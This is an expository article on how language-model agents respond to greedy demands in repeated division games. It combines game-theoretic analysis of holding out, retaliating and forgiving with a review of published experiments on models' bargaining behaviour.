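# Retaliation, forgiveness and reciprocity when language-model agents divide a sum over many rounds

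## The repeated division game and the behaviours in question

In a repeated division game, two players split a fixed sum, learn what each of them asked for, and then split a fresh sum of the same size, over a number of rounds set by the rules. Economists have long used these games to study bargaining and fairness among people. Researchers now also study language models, programs that produce text in reply to text, as agents that choose the moves. Part of the interest is practical because, as Affonso (2026) points out in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, companies have begun to use such agents to buy goods, negotiate contracts and settle disputes for people.

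When one player in a division game asks for too much, the other can punish, give in, or let the matter pass. After a quarrel, the two may or may not return to an even split. A language model's behaviour at that point depends partly on the model and partly on how much of the game's history it is given.

### Three games

In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share of a fixed sum at the same time. If the two demands fit within the sum, both players get what they asked for; if not, both get nothing. With 100 points to divide, demands of 50 and 50 or 60 and 40 are met in full. Demands of 60 and 50 total 110, so both players get nothing. Demands of 40 and 50 are met but leave 10 points unclaimed. Affonso had models divide 100 tokens in this game. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, ran it for five rounds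 with one dollar to divide and called it "divide a dollar".

In the plain version, the players cannot talk. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024), a mathematical treatment without language models, describes how they still bargain by observing each other's past demands and adapting to them. A demand is therefore both a claim on this round's sum and a signal to the partner about what to expect in the next round. For instance, a player who leaves points unclaimed may tempt the other to ask for more.

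A player's ability to punish a greedy partner depends heavily on what happens when their demands add up to more than the sum. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), two agents divide hats, books and balls by simultaneous proposals, and when the proposals exceed the stock, each agent receives a share in proportion to its claim. Applied to 100 points, that rule would give a player who asks for 60 against 50 about 54.5 points instead of nothing. Asking for more would always bring more, and a partner who held out for 50 would barely hurt the greedy player.

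In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the proposer offers 30 of 100 points and the responder accepts, the proposer earns 70 and the responder 30. If the responder rejects, both earn nothing. A responder who cares only about the points in this round should accept any positive offer. Rejecting this offer punishes the proposer, who loses 70 points, but the responder also gives up a known amount, 30 points.

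In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and there is no sum to divide. Affonso used the same payoffs as Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) did in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. A player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators.

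A greedy demand here means a demand for more than the equal share, or for more than the share the pair has settled on. It corresponds to defecting against a cooperating partner in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How a language model plays many rounds

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and continues it. At each move, the model's only record of the game is what the new prompt contains, unless the experimenter has given it some other form of memory.

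In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) sent each player a prompt containing the rules in plain words, the history of the game so far, and a request for the next choice. After each of the ten rounds, they added both players' choices and scores to the history, so a model could learn about its partner only from the prompt. They labelled the options with the neutral letters F and J so that a word such as "cooperate" could not influence the choice.

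Affonso reused the three blocks and drew the letters at random from six pairs. His prompts stated the number of rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros instead stated the chance that the match would end after each round, and the only memory they supplied was a list of up to 20 past moves from the current match. These differences matter because a player who knows that the current round is the last need not fear retaliation.

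Experimenters also differ in whether they let the model reason before it moves. Akata and colleagues asked for an answer of a single token, the smallest unit of text that a model produces. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked for written reasoning, usually called chain of thought, followed by a one-letter move.

In the dollar game, Potter and colleagues showed each agent its partner's explanation of the partner's demand after each round, followed by the agent's earnings for the round and its running total. An agent could therefore read its partner's reason for a large demand, which players in the silent version of the game cannot do. But the opening prompt described a single split and did not mention further rounds, so an agent had no particular reason at that stage to expect its partner to respond to a greedy demand.

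In their published example, the situation of interest arises by the second round. In the first round, Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, asked for 40 cents and Google's much smaller gemma-3-1b asked for 50. In the second, Phi-3-medium asked for 45 cents and its partner for 75, and both earned nothing. Phi-3-medium then wrote that it should "reassess" its strategy. The example ends there, so it doesn't show whether the model went on to punish its partner or give way.

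The agent remembers past rounds only through its prompt, so the experimenter decides how much of the past it sees. History length is the number of past rounds the agent can see when it decides. An agent that sees only the last two rounds cannot retaliate in round six for what its partner did in round three, except insofar as the effects still show in rounds four and five. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that agents with no record of past rounds act largely without regard to what their partner did, and that longer records can erode cooperation.

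The partner may be another copy of the same model (self-play), a different model (cross-play), or a script that follows a fixed rule chosen by the experimenter. A scripted partner makes the same unfair move in the same round against every model, which makes the models' responses easier to compare.

### Reading the next move

Suppose that an agent's prompt for round four contains the following record, invented for illustration, of a demand game over 100 points.

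| Round | Agent's demand | Partner's demand | Agent earned | Partner earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The agent must now choose a demand without knowing whether the partner will demand 60 again or go back to 50. Three answers stand out, and their payoffs (written with the agent's first) depend on which the partner does.

| Agent's demand in round 4 | Partner goes back to 50 | Partner repeats 60 |
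|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 50 | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 |
| 40 | 40 and 50 | 40 and 60 |

Retaliation means answering a greedy demand with an action that lowers the partner's payoff. The clearest example here is a demand of 60, which leaves the partner with nothing even if it has already gone back to demanding 50. The retaliating agent also earns nothing in that round.

An agent yields when it lowers its demand so that the partner's greedy demand fits within the sum. If the agent demands 40 and the partner demands 60 again, both get paid, but this also shows the partner that demanding 60 works.

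Forgiveness means returning to a fair demand after the offence, which in round four is a demand of 50. This is also the hardest move to interpret. If the partner has also returned to 50, the two are cooperating again. If the partner repeats 60, the demand of 50 blocks the split a second time and looks more like a refusal to give in. An agent that repeats its own last move whatever the partner did, a tendency known as persistence, would also demand 50. Distinguishing these possibilities requires later rounds or many games with different histories.

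Reciprocity is a pattern over several rounds in which an agent's next move depends on its partner's earlier moves, so that it answers fair demands with fair ones and hard demands with hard ones. An agent that asks for 50 after its partner's fair rounds and for 60 after the greedy one is reciprocating, unless it would have asked for 60 in round four anyway. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measures reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma as the difference between how often a player cooperates after its partner has cooperated and how often it does so after its partner has defected. A player that cooperates 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second has a reciprocity of 50 percentage points. A player that ignores its partner's moves scores zero, however often it cooperates.

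### Forgiveness before and after the partner returns

Researchers use "forgiveness" for two different behaviours, which two continuations of the invented record illustrate. If the agent asks for 50 in round four, it forgives straight after the offence, before the partner has given any sign of going back to 50. If the agent instead asks for 60 in round four, while the partner goes back to 50, and then asks for 50 in round five, it forgives only after the partner has returned.

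Affonso measures immediate forgiveness with a forgiveness rate, the probability that a player cooperates in the round after its opponent has defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros call a strategy forgiving if it cooperates again as soon as the opponent does. A player that punishes every defection once and then cooperates when its opponent does is forgiving by their definition but scores zero on Affonso's rate, the same as a player that never cooperates again after a defection. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model retaliates briefly or indefinitely.

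*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a study of human players by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, offers better terms. It defines leniency as not retaliating for a first defection, and forgiveness as trying to return to cooperation after inflicting a punishment. In the study, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in most of which chance sometimes flipped a player's intended move. Leniency was common in the games where chance flipped one move in eight and the payoffs could support cooperation. Subjects in those games cooperated in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds right after a partner's first defection. Forgiveness was much less common. Once cooperation had broken down and subjects had defected themselves, they returned to it in only 18 to 33 per cent of the following rounds. This measure of forgiveness does not require the partner to have returned to cooperation first, so it includes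 some attempts to cooperate with a partner who was still defecting.

### Tit-for-tat, its generous variant and grim trigger

Researchers often use three strategies from the prisoner's dilemma, both as scripted partners and as benchmarks for describing a model's behaviour. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, so it punishes every defection immediately and cooperates again as soon as the partner does. Generous tit-for-tat does the same but sometimes cooperates after a defection; Affonso, like Payne and Alloui-Cros, sets the chance of this at 10 per cent. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and then always defects.

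All three strategies apply to the demand game if demanding 50 counts as cooperation and demanding 60 counts as defection. After the invented record, a tit-for-tat player demands 60 in round four and returns to 50 one round after its partner does. A grim-trigger player demands 60 in every remaining round. A generous tit-for-tat player usually demands 60 but has a one-in-ten chance of staying at 50.

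The generosity matters when two such players meet. If both play plain tit-for-tat, the agent copies the partner's 60 in round four while the partner copies the agent's 50, and they keep swapping demands each round. The demands always add up to 110, so neither player earns another point. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same alternation gives each player 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 a round, compared with the 3 they would earn by cooperating. Two generous players break the cycle as soon as one of them lets an offence pass. At a 10 per cent chance per round, that takes ten rounds on average, which is as long as the whole game in many of these experiments.

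### Why the prisoner's dilemma serves as evidence on division

Researchers have often had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but have rarely had them divide a sum repeatedly. Both games have the features that matter most here: an outcome both players can accept, a move that tries to gain at the partner's expense, and a record that lets the partner see that move and respond. The response is also easy to classify in the prisoner's dilemma because there are only two moves.

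In Affonso's game, a player can only cooperate or defect after a defection, so the forgiveness rate and the retaliation rate (the probability of defecting after a defection) must add up to one. Cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting counts as forgiveness, although it is also a way of yielding, because it gives the partner the top payoff. In the demand game, a player forgives by asking for 50 and yields by asking for 40. The games also differ in how greed is rewarded. A defector immediately gets 5 points against a cooperator, while a player who asks for 60 gains only if the partner yields.

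Affonso's data give another reason for care in generalising from the prisoner's dilemma to division games. When different models played each other, their average demands in the Nash demand game lay between 32 and 51 per cent of the sum, regardless of how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so more cooperative models do not seem to demand less. But these are averages over whole games, and they show little about what a model does in the round after its partner has demanded 60.

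## What theory says about punishing a greedy demand

After its partner demands 60 of 100 points, a player can settle for 40 or hold out for an equal split, perhaps earning nothing for some time. Game theorists analyse such choices by looking for Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which neither player could earn more by changing only its own.

In one round of the Nash demand game, every exact division of the sum is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose one player demands 60 of 100 and the other demands 40. If the first player asks for more, the demands exceed the sum and it earns nothing, and if it asks for less, it earns less. The same reasoning applies to the second player, and to demands of 50 and 50 or 99 and 1. In the smaller version of the game in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019), players can ask for 3, 5 or 7 of 10 units, and the equilibria are the three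 pairs of demands that add up to 10.

If players may ask for the whole sum, there is one more equilibrium, in which both demand all 100 points. Both earn nothing, but neither could earn anything by asking for less, because the other is demanding every point. Players can use this outcome as a punishment.

An equal split therefore needs no threat to sustain it once both players expect it. A player who raises its demand from 50 to 60 while its partner stays at 50 immediately loses 50 points. A 60–40 split is stable for the same reason.

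### What repetition adds

The main result on repeated games is the folk theorem. If a game has no known end and the players care enough about later rounds, they can sustain, as an equilibrium, any average payoffs the game can produce, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff its partner could hold it to. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who value later rounds less than earlier ones. The discount factor, d, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round relative to this one. It can also stand for the chance that the game continues.

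In the demand game, a player who always demands 100 can leave the other player with nothing, so almost any division meets the theorem's condition. Two players can sustain a 50–50 split, a 90–10 split, or an arrangement where they take turns getting 60.

They can even sustain a wasteful arrangement in which both ask for 30, but here they do need a threat. Either player could ask for 70 and earn 40 points more in that round. If the other player would respond by demanding all 100 from then on, the greedy player would earn 70 once and then nothing. Staying at 30 is worth 30 / (1 − d) in total, which is at least 70 when d is at least 4/7 (about 0.57). The threat is credible because a player loses nothing by demanding 100 from a partner who does the same.

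Repetition thus makes fair splits sustainable without favouring them over unfair ones. A player who has received 40 in every round cannot tell from the theorem whether resisting would raise that to 50.

### Holding out or giving in

If the partner insists on 60, the player can yield by demanding 40 in every round, or hold at 50 until the partner gives way. Yielding is worth 40 / (1 − d) in total. If the partner gives way after k blocked rounds, holding brings nothing for k rounds and 50 a round afterwards, which is worth 50 × d^k / (1 − d). Holding is therefore better if d^k is greater than 0.8.

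At a discount factor of 0.95, d^4 is about 0.81 and d^5 about 0.77, so holding is worthwhile if the partner gives way within four rounds. The limit is two rounds at 0.9 and 22 rounds at 0.99. At 0.8 or below, holding is never worthwhile.

The calculation is simpler when both players know that the game lasts ten rounds and value all ten equally. Yielding earns 400 points. Holding earns 450 if the partner gives way after one blocked round, 400 after two and 350 after three, so it beats yielding only if the partner gives way after one. In general, holding earns more only if the blocked rounds make up less than a fifth of the rounds that remain. In a five-round game, such as the dollar game that Potter and colleagues ran, a player who holds out from the start can at best break even.

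If the partner never gives way, the player loses 40 points in every round it holds and gains nothing later, so the best response is to yield immediately. But the player does not know in advance which kind of partner it has. It could hold for one round and then yield if the partner demands 60 again. In the ten-round game, this earns 450 points if the partner gives way and 360 if it does not, compared with 400 for yielding from the start. Testing the partner this way is worthwhile if the chance that it gives way is more than 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If the game has no fixed end and the discount factor is 0.95, a chance of just over 21 per cent is enough.

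The greedy partner faces a similar choice. It gives up the 50 a round it could earn by going back to a fair demand, in the hope of earning 60 later. Insisting is worthwhile if d^k is greater than 5/6, which at d = 0.95 means up to three rounds. The player who wants an equal split can gain from holding out slightly longer, because going from 40 to 50 raises its income by a quarter, while going from 50 to 60 raises the partner's by only a fifth. But neither player knows the other's limit, and if each expects the other to give way soon, both can lose more than either would gain by winning.

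### Payoff rules that reward greed immediately

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector gains immediately, so even a fair arrangement needs a threat to sustain it. Against a grim-trigger partner, a player who always cooperates earns 3 a round, worth 3 / (1 − d) in total, where d is the discount factor. A player who defects earns 5 once and 1 a round afterwards, worth 5 + d / (1 − d). Cooperating earns at least as much when d is at least 0.5. If d is the chance of another round, a game at that threshold lasts two rounds on average.

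Somewhat patient players can deter defection with a short punishment and then forgive. With the same payoffs, two rounds of mutual defection followed by a return to cooperation are enough if the discount factor is at least about 0.62. A single round is too short at any discount factor below 1, because the defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 points later, when they are worth less.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar threshold for the donation game, in which one player can give up points so that another gains more. Players change partners after every round, but they can all see the full history, and they refuse to help anyone who has refused others. Cooperation is then sustainable if the discount factor is at least the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the giver loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5, the threshold is 0.2. Never helping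 is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, as is permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

A greedy demand also brings an immediate gain under the proportional rule in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. If 10 hats are available and one player asks for 10 while the other asks for 5, they receive 6.67 and 3.33. In the Nash demand game, both would receive nothing.

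Mutual greed does harm in this game because each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and at least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. If both players valued every item equally, mutual greed would be harmless, since each would receive half. The players do best by leaving each item to whoever values it more, which earns them about 128 points each per round. A player who claims everything from a partner who cooperates in this way averages 141.7 points and leaves the partner 68.3. If both claim everything, they average 82.5 each. On these figures, grim trigger would sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least roughly a quarter.

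The table compares the immediate effects of greed and punishment on the player's own payoff.

| Game | Turning greedy against a fair partner | Answering greed with greed instead of giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Nash demand game, with demands of 50 and 60 | Loses 50 | Loses 40 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gains 2 | Gains 1 |
| Proportional division of hats, books and balls | Gains about 14 | Gains about 14 |

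Whether a greedy demand earns more, and how much a player loses by punishing it, therefore depends on the payoff rule. In the prisoner's dilemma and under the proportional rule, a player who expects its partner to be greedy again earns more in that round by retaliating, even if it has no interest in punishing anyone. In the Nash demand game, a player who retaliates loses 40 points, much as a responder who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game loses the amount offered. An agent that readily defects against defectors might therefore still yield to a greedy demand in the Nash demand game.

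### A model of the next demand

The holding-or-yielding calculation assumes the partner insists on 60 and then suddenly gives way. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* presents a more gradual model of how players choose their next demand, based on experiments with people.

When the two demands exceed the sum, a player who asked for half or less stays close to its previous demand. A player who asked for more than half reduces its demand in proportion to the excess. After demands of 50 and 60 on a sum of 100, the first player stays at about 50 and the second comes down to about 54.5. These demands still exceed the sum, so both players earn nothing again. If the first player keeps to 50, the second's expected demand falls to 52.2, then 51.1, then 50.5. It approaches the equal split without reaching it, but random variation in the model can still bring the two demands within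 the sum.

When the demands fit but leave something unclaimed, both players raise their demands to take up the rest, again in proportion to what they asked for. Demands of 40 and 50 become about 44.4 and 55.6, so the player who asked for less still gets less. If they asked for 40 and 60, nothing is left over and neither has a reason to change their demand. In this model, yielding once can make an unequal split last, while holding at 50 gradually brings a greedy partner's demand down. The model has no retaliation, since players tend to lower their demands or keep them steady after a blocked round.

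The same work tested this rule in simulated games of 60 rounds against a player that planned ahead. The planner's objective combined its own earnings with leaving as little of the sum unclaimed as possible, in a balance that varied between games. With a fixed, imprecise model of its partner, it reached compatible demands in 52 per cent of rounds on average. This rose to 66 per cent when it learned its partner's habits from past demands, and to 92 per cent when two learning planners played each other. The record of past demands evidently helped players avoid conflicting demands, but the planners' objective gave them a reason to avoid conflict that a purely self-interested player would lack.

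### Whether the equal split survives

In evolutionary models, simulated players follow simple rules instead of calculating what is best. Rules that earn more spread through the population, and random changes introduce new ones. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* reports that in the one-round demand game, a population is more likely to arrive at equal demands than at a mixture of high and low ones. Mixed populations are wasteful because two players with high demands earn nothing when they meet, and two with low demands leave part of the sum unclaimed.

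Nguyen and Andreozzi, in *Tough Behavior in the Repeated Bargaining Game*, used simulations to test whether this result holds when the game is repeated. Their agents could demand 8, 5 or 2 of 10 units. Each agent's strategy specified an opening demand and a response to each of the nine possible outcomes of the previous round, which allows 59,049 strategies. When pairs played only one round, the population settled on an equal split, and random mistakes almost never moved it away from that.

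When pairs met repeatedly, the equal split sometimes broke down. In some periods, most agents opened by demanding 8 and switched to 5 in the second round, so they reached the fair split only after wasting a round. In other periods, many agents demanded 8 whatever happened, and survived because others gave in and asked for 2. At one point in one run, 73 per cent of the agents were switching between 8 and 5 in step with each other. They alternated between earning nothing and earning 5, an average of 2.5 instead of the 5 they could have had.

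Patience made these breakdowns more common. When the agents gave little weight to later rounds, the equal split was very stable, but as the discount factor approached 1, bad periods appeared consistently. The holding-or-yielding calculation helps to explain this, because patience lets both players wait longer for a better share. At a discount factor of 0.95, a player who could have 2 by yielding would do better to wait up to 17 rounds for 5, and a partner who could have 5 would do better to wait up to nine rounds for 8. Even so, Nguyen and Andreozzi found that the population spent much of its time at the equal split.

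*Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) also reports more fairness in short games than in long ones. In this version of the ultimatum game, one player offers either half of the sum or a small amount, while the other simultaneously demands either half or the small amount. If the first offers the small amount and the second demands half, both earn nothing. Some players always choose half, some always choose the small amount, and others copy their partner's last move.

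In this game, a player who demands half and then copies a low offer reduces its own demand, which rewards the unfair partner instead of punishing it. A partner who offers the high amount, h, earns 1 − h in every round. One who offers the low amount, l, earns nothing in the first round and 1 − l, nearly the whole sum, in every later round. A population of copiers can therefore resist players who are always unfair only if the discount factor is below (1 − h) / (1 − l). With h at 0.5 and l at 0.05, the limit is about 0.53, which corresponds to an average game of just over two rounds.

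Players who demand half in every round are harder to exploit. Together with offerers who copy, they can resist always-unfair newcomers in games of any length, because they never accept an unfair offer, but they cannot resist every mixture of newcomers. When Mandal and colleagues let new strategies appear at random over long periods, populations were fairer at a discount factor of 0.3 than at 0.9, where games last longer. The longer games gave unfair players more time to profit from partners who had yielded, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma longer games make cooperation easier to sustain.

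The chance to replay the game after a rejection can also benefit both sides. In the simulations of *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014), this chance gave responders more reason to reject low offers. But when the chance was moderate, proposers offered slightly less, since they too might get a second attempt. In *A Reactive-Darwinian Model for the Ultimatum Game* (2019), where players adjusted their offers over time, the average offer settled at half the sum only for particular mixtures of strategies.

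All these simulated players follow rules that spread according to how much they earn. A language model's habits come from its training and may not be the ones that earn the most in repeated division. The simulations are therefore more useful for judging whether a response to greed would be profitable than for predicting which response a model will choose.

### Mistakes and the value of forgiveness

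A player may also make a greedy demand or defect by mistake, and severe punishment then reduces what both players earn. Suppose two grim-trigger players in the prisoner's dilemma each have a 1% chance of defecting by accident in any round. The first accident will happen after about 50 rounds on average, and from then on both earn 1 point a round instead of 3. If one move in eight is flipped at random, as in some of the games that Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran with people, the first accident will happen after about four rounds.

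A single accident can also start the cycle of alternating defections between two tit-for-tat players. The cycle is worth 5 / (1 − d²) to the player who retaliates first, where d is the discount factor, while forgiving immediately is worth 3 / (1 − d). Forgiving is therefore better if d is above two-thirds. The risk is that the partner defected on purpose and will do so again. The forgiving player then earns 0 instead of 1 and shows its partner that defecting works.

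A player gives up less by forgiving in the demand game than in the prisoner's dilemma, where it has to choose between forgiving and protecting itself. In the demand game, a player who asks for 50 every round forgives a partner who asked for 60 by mistake, and also denies any profit to a partner who keeps asking for 60. Retaliating with 60 earns more only if the partner gives in and asks for 40.

### Threats and a known last round

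A known last round removes the usual reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can punish a last-round defection, so both players defect. They have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, because they will both defect in the last round whatever they do. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

Zhu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the donation game. When the number of rounds is known, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player's plan remains its best choice at every point in the game, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. Making the whole history public does not change the result.

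The demand game does not unravel in this way, because its last round has many equilibria. Two players could plan to split the last sum 50–50 if both have been fair, and 80–20 against a player who has not. Either split is stable once both expect it, so the threat is credible even with no rounds left to follow. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that, under weak conditions, a long enough game with a known end can come close to any average payoffs that the folk theorem allows. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet those conditions, because its only one-round equilibrium gives each player the worst that its partner could impose. Yet Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a small doubt about the other player's payoffs can make cooperation possible again in long games with a known end.

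Holding out becomes less worthwhile as the end approaches. With five or fewer rounds left, a player who could get 40 a round by yielding cannot gain by holding out for 50, even if its partner gives way after a single blocked round. With six or fewer left, a partner who could get 50 a round cannot gain by insisting on 60. In the last round, a player who is sure its partner will demand 60 earns 40 by yielding and nothing by refusing.

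A greedy demand in the last round still fails if the partner asks for 50 as before. So even if language models defect more in the known last round of a prisoner's dilemma, they need not become greedier at the end of a division game.

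## Experiments with repeated simultaneous demands

In theory, a player should resist a greedy demand only if the partner is likely to back down soon. Few experiments have put language models in that position, and most published results are averages over whole games.

### Average demands in the Nash demand game

Affonso ran the broadest experiment, with 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, one of which was the Nash demand game with 100 tokens. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt contained the full record of play. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted partners, with five games per pairing. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only the scripted partners, each of them once.

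Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 per cent of the sum on average, in the lower half of the 32 to 51 per cent range for cross-play. OpenAI's newest models asked for more, though Affonso gives no figure for them.

Demands this low waste part of the sum. Two players who each ask for 41 tokens leave 18 unclaimed, and two who ask for 32 leave 36. Caution seems more likely than generosity to explain the low demands. As proposers in the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models proposed to keep 50 to 60 per cent for themselves, but they asked for less when both players made demands at once and demands exceeding the sum would leave both with nothing.

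Affonso's results for the game of chicken also suggest that models play cautiously. Each player either swerves, which is safe but concedes the advantage, or drives straight on, which wins unless the other does the same. Twenty of the 25 models drove straight on in fewer than 9 per cent of rounds. The game has much the same structure as a Nash demand game in which players can ask only for 40 or 60.

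Affonso offers weak evidence that more cooperative models do not demand less. The four most cooperative models, which cooperated in about 70 per cent of rounds, did not take part in cross-play. Among the models that took part, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 57 per cent. He gives no correlation between cooperation and demands, and his comparison of developers suggests the opposite, since Anthropic's models cooperated more on average than OpenAI's and demanded less than OpenAI's newest models.

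### What the averages conceal

For each Nash demand game, Affonso calculated the mean and standard deviation of the agent's demands. Neither measures how the agent responded to its partner. The invented agents below all demand 41 tokens on average.

| Behaviour over ten rounds | Demands | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious throughout | 41 every round | 41 | 0 |
| Yields after a clash in round one | 50 once, then 40 nine times | 41 | 3 |
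| Raises its demand in the last round | 40 nine times, then 50 | 41 | 3 |
| Turns hard on a partner that took advantage of it | 35 seven times, then 55 three times | 41 | 9 |

The standard deviation distinguishes the cautious agent from the others, but it is the same for the agent that yields and the agent that asks for more at the end.

Results against scripted partners are also hard to interpret without knowing what the scripts asked for. An agent that asked for 40 on average was yielding if the script always asked for 60, but was being cautious if the script always asked for 50. Affonso's supplement describes the scripts for this kind of game only as fitted to the game's equilibrium.

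Affonso does not analyze, in his paper or its supplement, what models demand after a round of incompatible demands. His calculations of how models respond to their partner's last move cover only the games he classes as cooperation games. But he has published the choices from every round, so anyone could do the analysis for the Nash demand game.

It would start with the rounds in which the demands exceeded 100 although the agent had asked for 50 or less, which means that the partner was the greedy one. The agent's next demand then falls into one of four groups:

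- higher than before, which is retaliation if it would again leave the partner with nothing;
- unchanged, which could be resistance, forgiveness or persistence;
- low enough to fit the partner's last demand, which is yielding;
- lower than before, but still too high to fit.

The same count for rounds in which the demands fit within the sum would provide a baseline. Without it, an agent whose demands drift downwards anyway would seem to yield. Interpreting the unchanged demands would also require following the agent for another round or two and separating the cases by whether the partner had lowered its demand.

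If all the games ran as planned, each of the sixteen models played 75 ten-round games against other models, which gives 675 pairs of consecutive rounds per model. With demands this low, clashes may be uncommon, so far fewer of those pairs could be useful. The nine models that played only against scripts would provide too few useful pairs for separate estimates.

Affonso's experiment also includes a similar game, called a "commons dilemma", in which players each harvest up to 50 units of a shared resource. If the total exceeds 70, everyone gets nothing; otherwise, each player keeps what it took. With two players, this is a Nash demand game over 70 units in which nobody can ask for more than 50. Affonso classes it as a cooperation game and combines its results with those of nine other games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Analyzing the commons dilemma results separately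 would provide more evidence on how models respond to greedy demands.

The dollar game that Potter and colleagues ran has a similar limitation. They tested 23 open-weight models in all 276 possible pairings, including each model with itself. They measured cooperation by each agent's total earnings over five rounds, which don't show what it earned in each round. An agent that earned $2 may have received 40 cents in every round, or 50 cents in four rounds and nothing in the other because of a clash.

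Potter and colleagues tested whether models cooperate better with partners whose internal representations of language are similar to their own. More similar pairs did achieve better results in the dollar game and three other games. In the dollar game, however, similar models may earn more simply because they tend to make compatible demands from the start, so their higher earnings don't show that they are better at ending a conflict.

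### Dividing items that the players value differently

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* provides clearer evidence on how agents respond to a greedy partner. Its two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each of ten rounds under the proportional rule, which rewards greed immediately. Both agents know how much each type of item is worth to themselves and to the other, and these values change every round.

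Suppose a hat is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob, a book is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and a ball is worth 10 to both.

| Proposals | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|
| Alice claims the hats, Bob the books, and each claims half the balls | 150 | 150 |
| Each claims half of everything | 105 | 105 |
| Alice claims the hats and half the balls; Bob claims everything | 83 | 172 |
| Both claim everything | 105 | 105 |

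Splitting each kind of item equally is therefore as wasteful as mutual greed. A reciprocating player instead leaves its partner the items that the partner values more, as long as the partner does the same. If Bob claims everything, Alice can retaliate by claiming everything too, including the books she hardly wants. This raises her payoff by 22 points and cuts Bob's by 67. Averaged over the possible values, retaliation lowers the greedy partner's payoff by about 59 points a round.

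Redrawing the values also helps to separate reciprocity from persistence. Claiming all the hats may be cooperative in one round and greedy in the next, so an agent cannot keep cooperating just by repeating its last proposal, as it could in the Nash demand game by asking for 50 every time.

The researchers first trained several small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, by ordinary reinforcement learning. In this method, a model plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that earned it more points. All the models became greedy. In the item game, they learned to claim as much as possible of everything, including items worth more to their partner. Qwen models briefly scored better than they would have under mutual greed, then fell back to it.

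The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in eight separate runs using Advantage Alignment, a method that adds a form of reciprocity to the training. The method favours moves that help an agent's partner if the agent has recently done well, and moves that hurt the partner if the agent has done badly.

The trained agents also played a related game, Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other. Rock-paper-scissors hands decide who values the coins more, but each player sees only its own hand. The players exchange one message each before proposing, and see both hands afterwards. The table shows average points per round against a greedy partner.

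| Agent facing the greedy partner | Item game: agent / partner | Coin game: agent / partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Also greedy | 82.5 / 82.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 |

The agents trained with Advantage Alignment kept their losses small and took away most of the greedy partner's profit. In a published example from the item game, the partner claims everything in round two, and the agent retaliates in rounds three and four. Once the partner cooperates again, the agent forgives it and also returns to cooperating.

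However, the training runs differed in ways that don't show in the averages. In the item game, two of the eight runs produced always-greedy agents. Against a greedy partner, a perfect tit-for-tat player would lose only the first round, earning about 81.1 points a round to the partner's 88.4. Six such players and two always-greedy ones would average 81.4, and their partners 86.9, which is close to the published result. An always-greedy agent looks much like one that retaliates when both play against greedy agents.

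The two are easier to tell apart when the partner cooperates. When each trained agent played a copy of itself, the agents earned 109.8 points a round on average, about 86 per cent of what full cooperation would bring. Against a partner that always cooperated, they earned 134 and the partner earned 102.7. The two greedy runs explain only part of this gap, so some of the other agents must also have taken advantage of a partner that never punished them.

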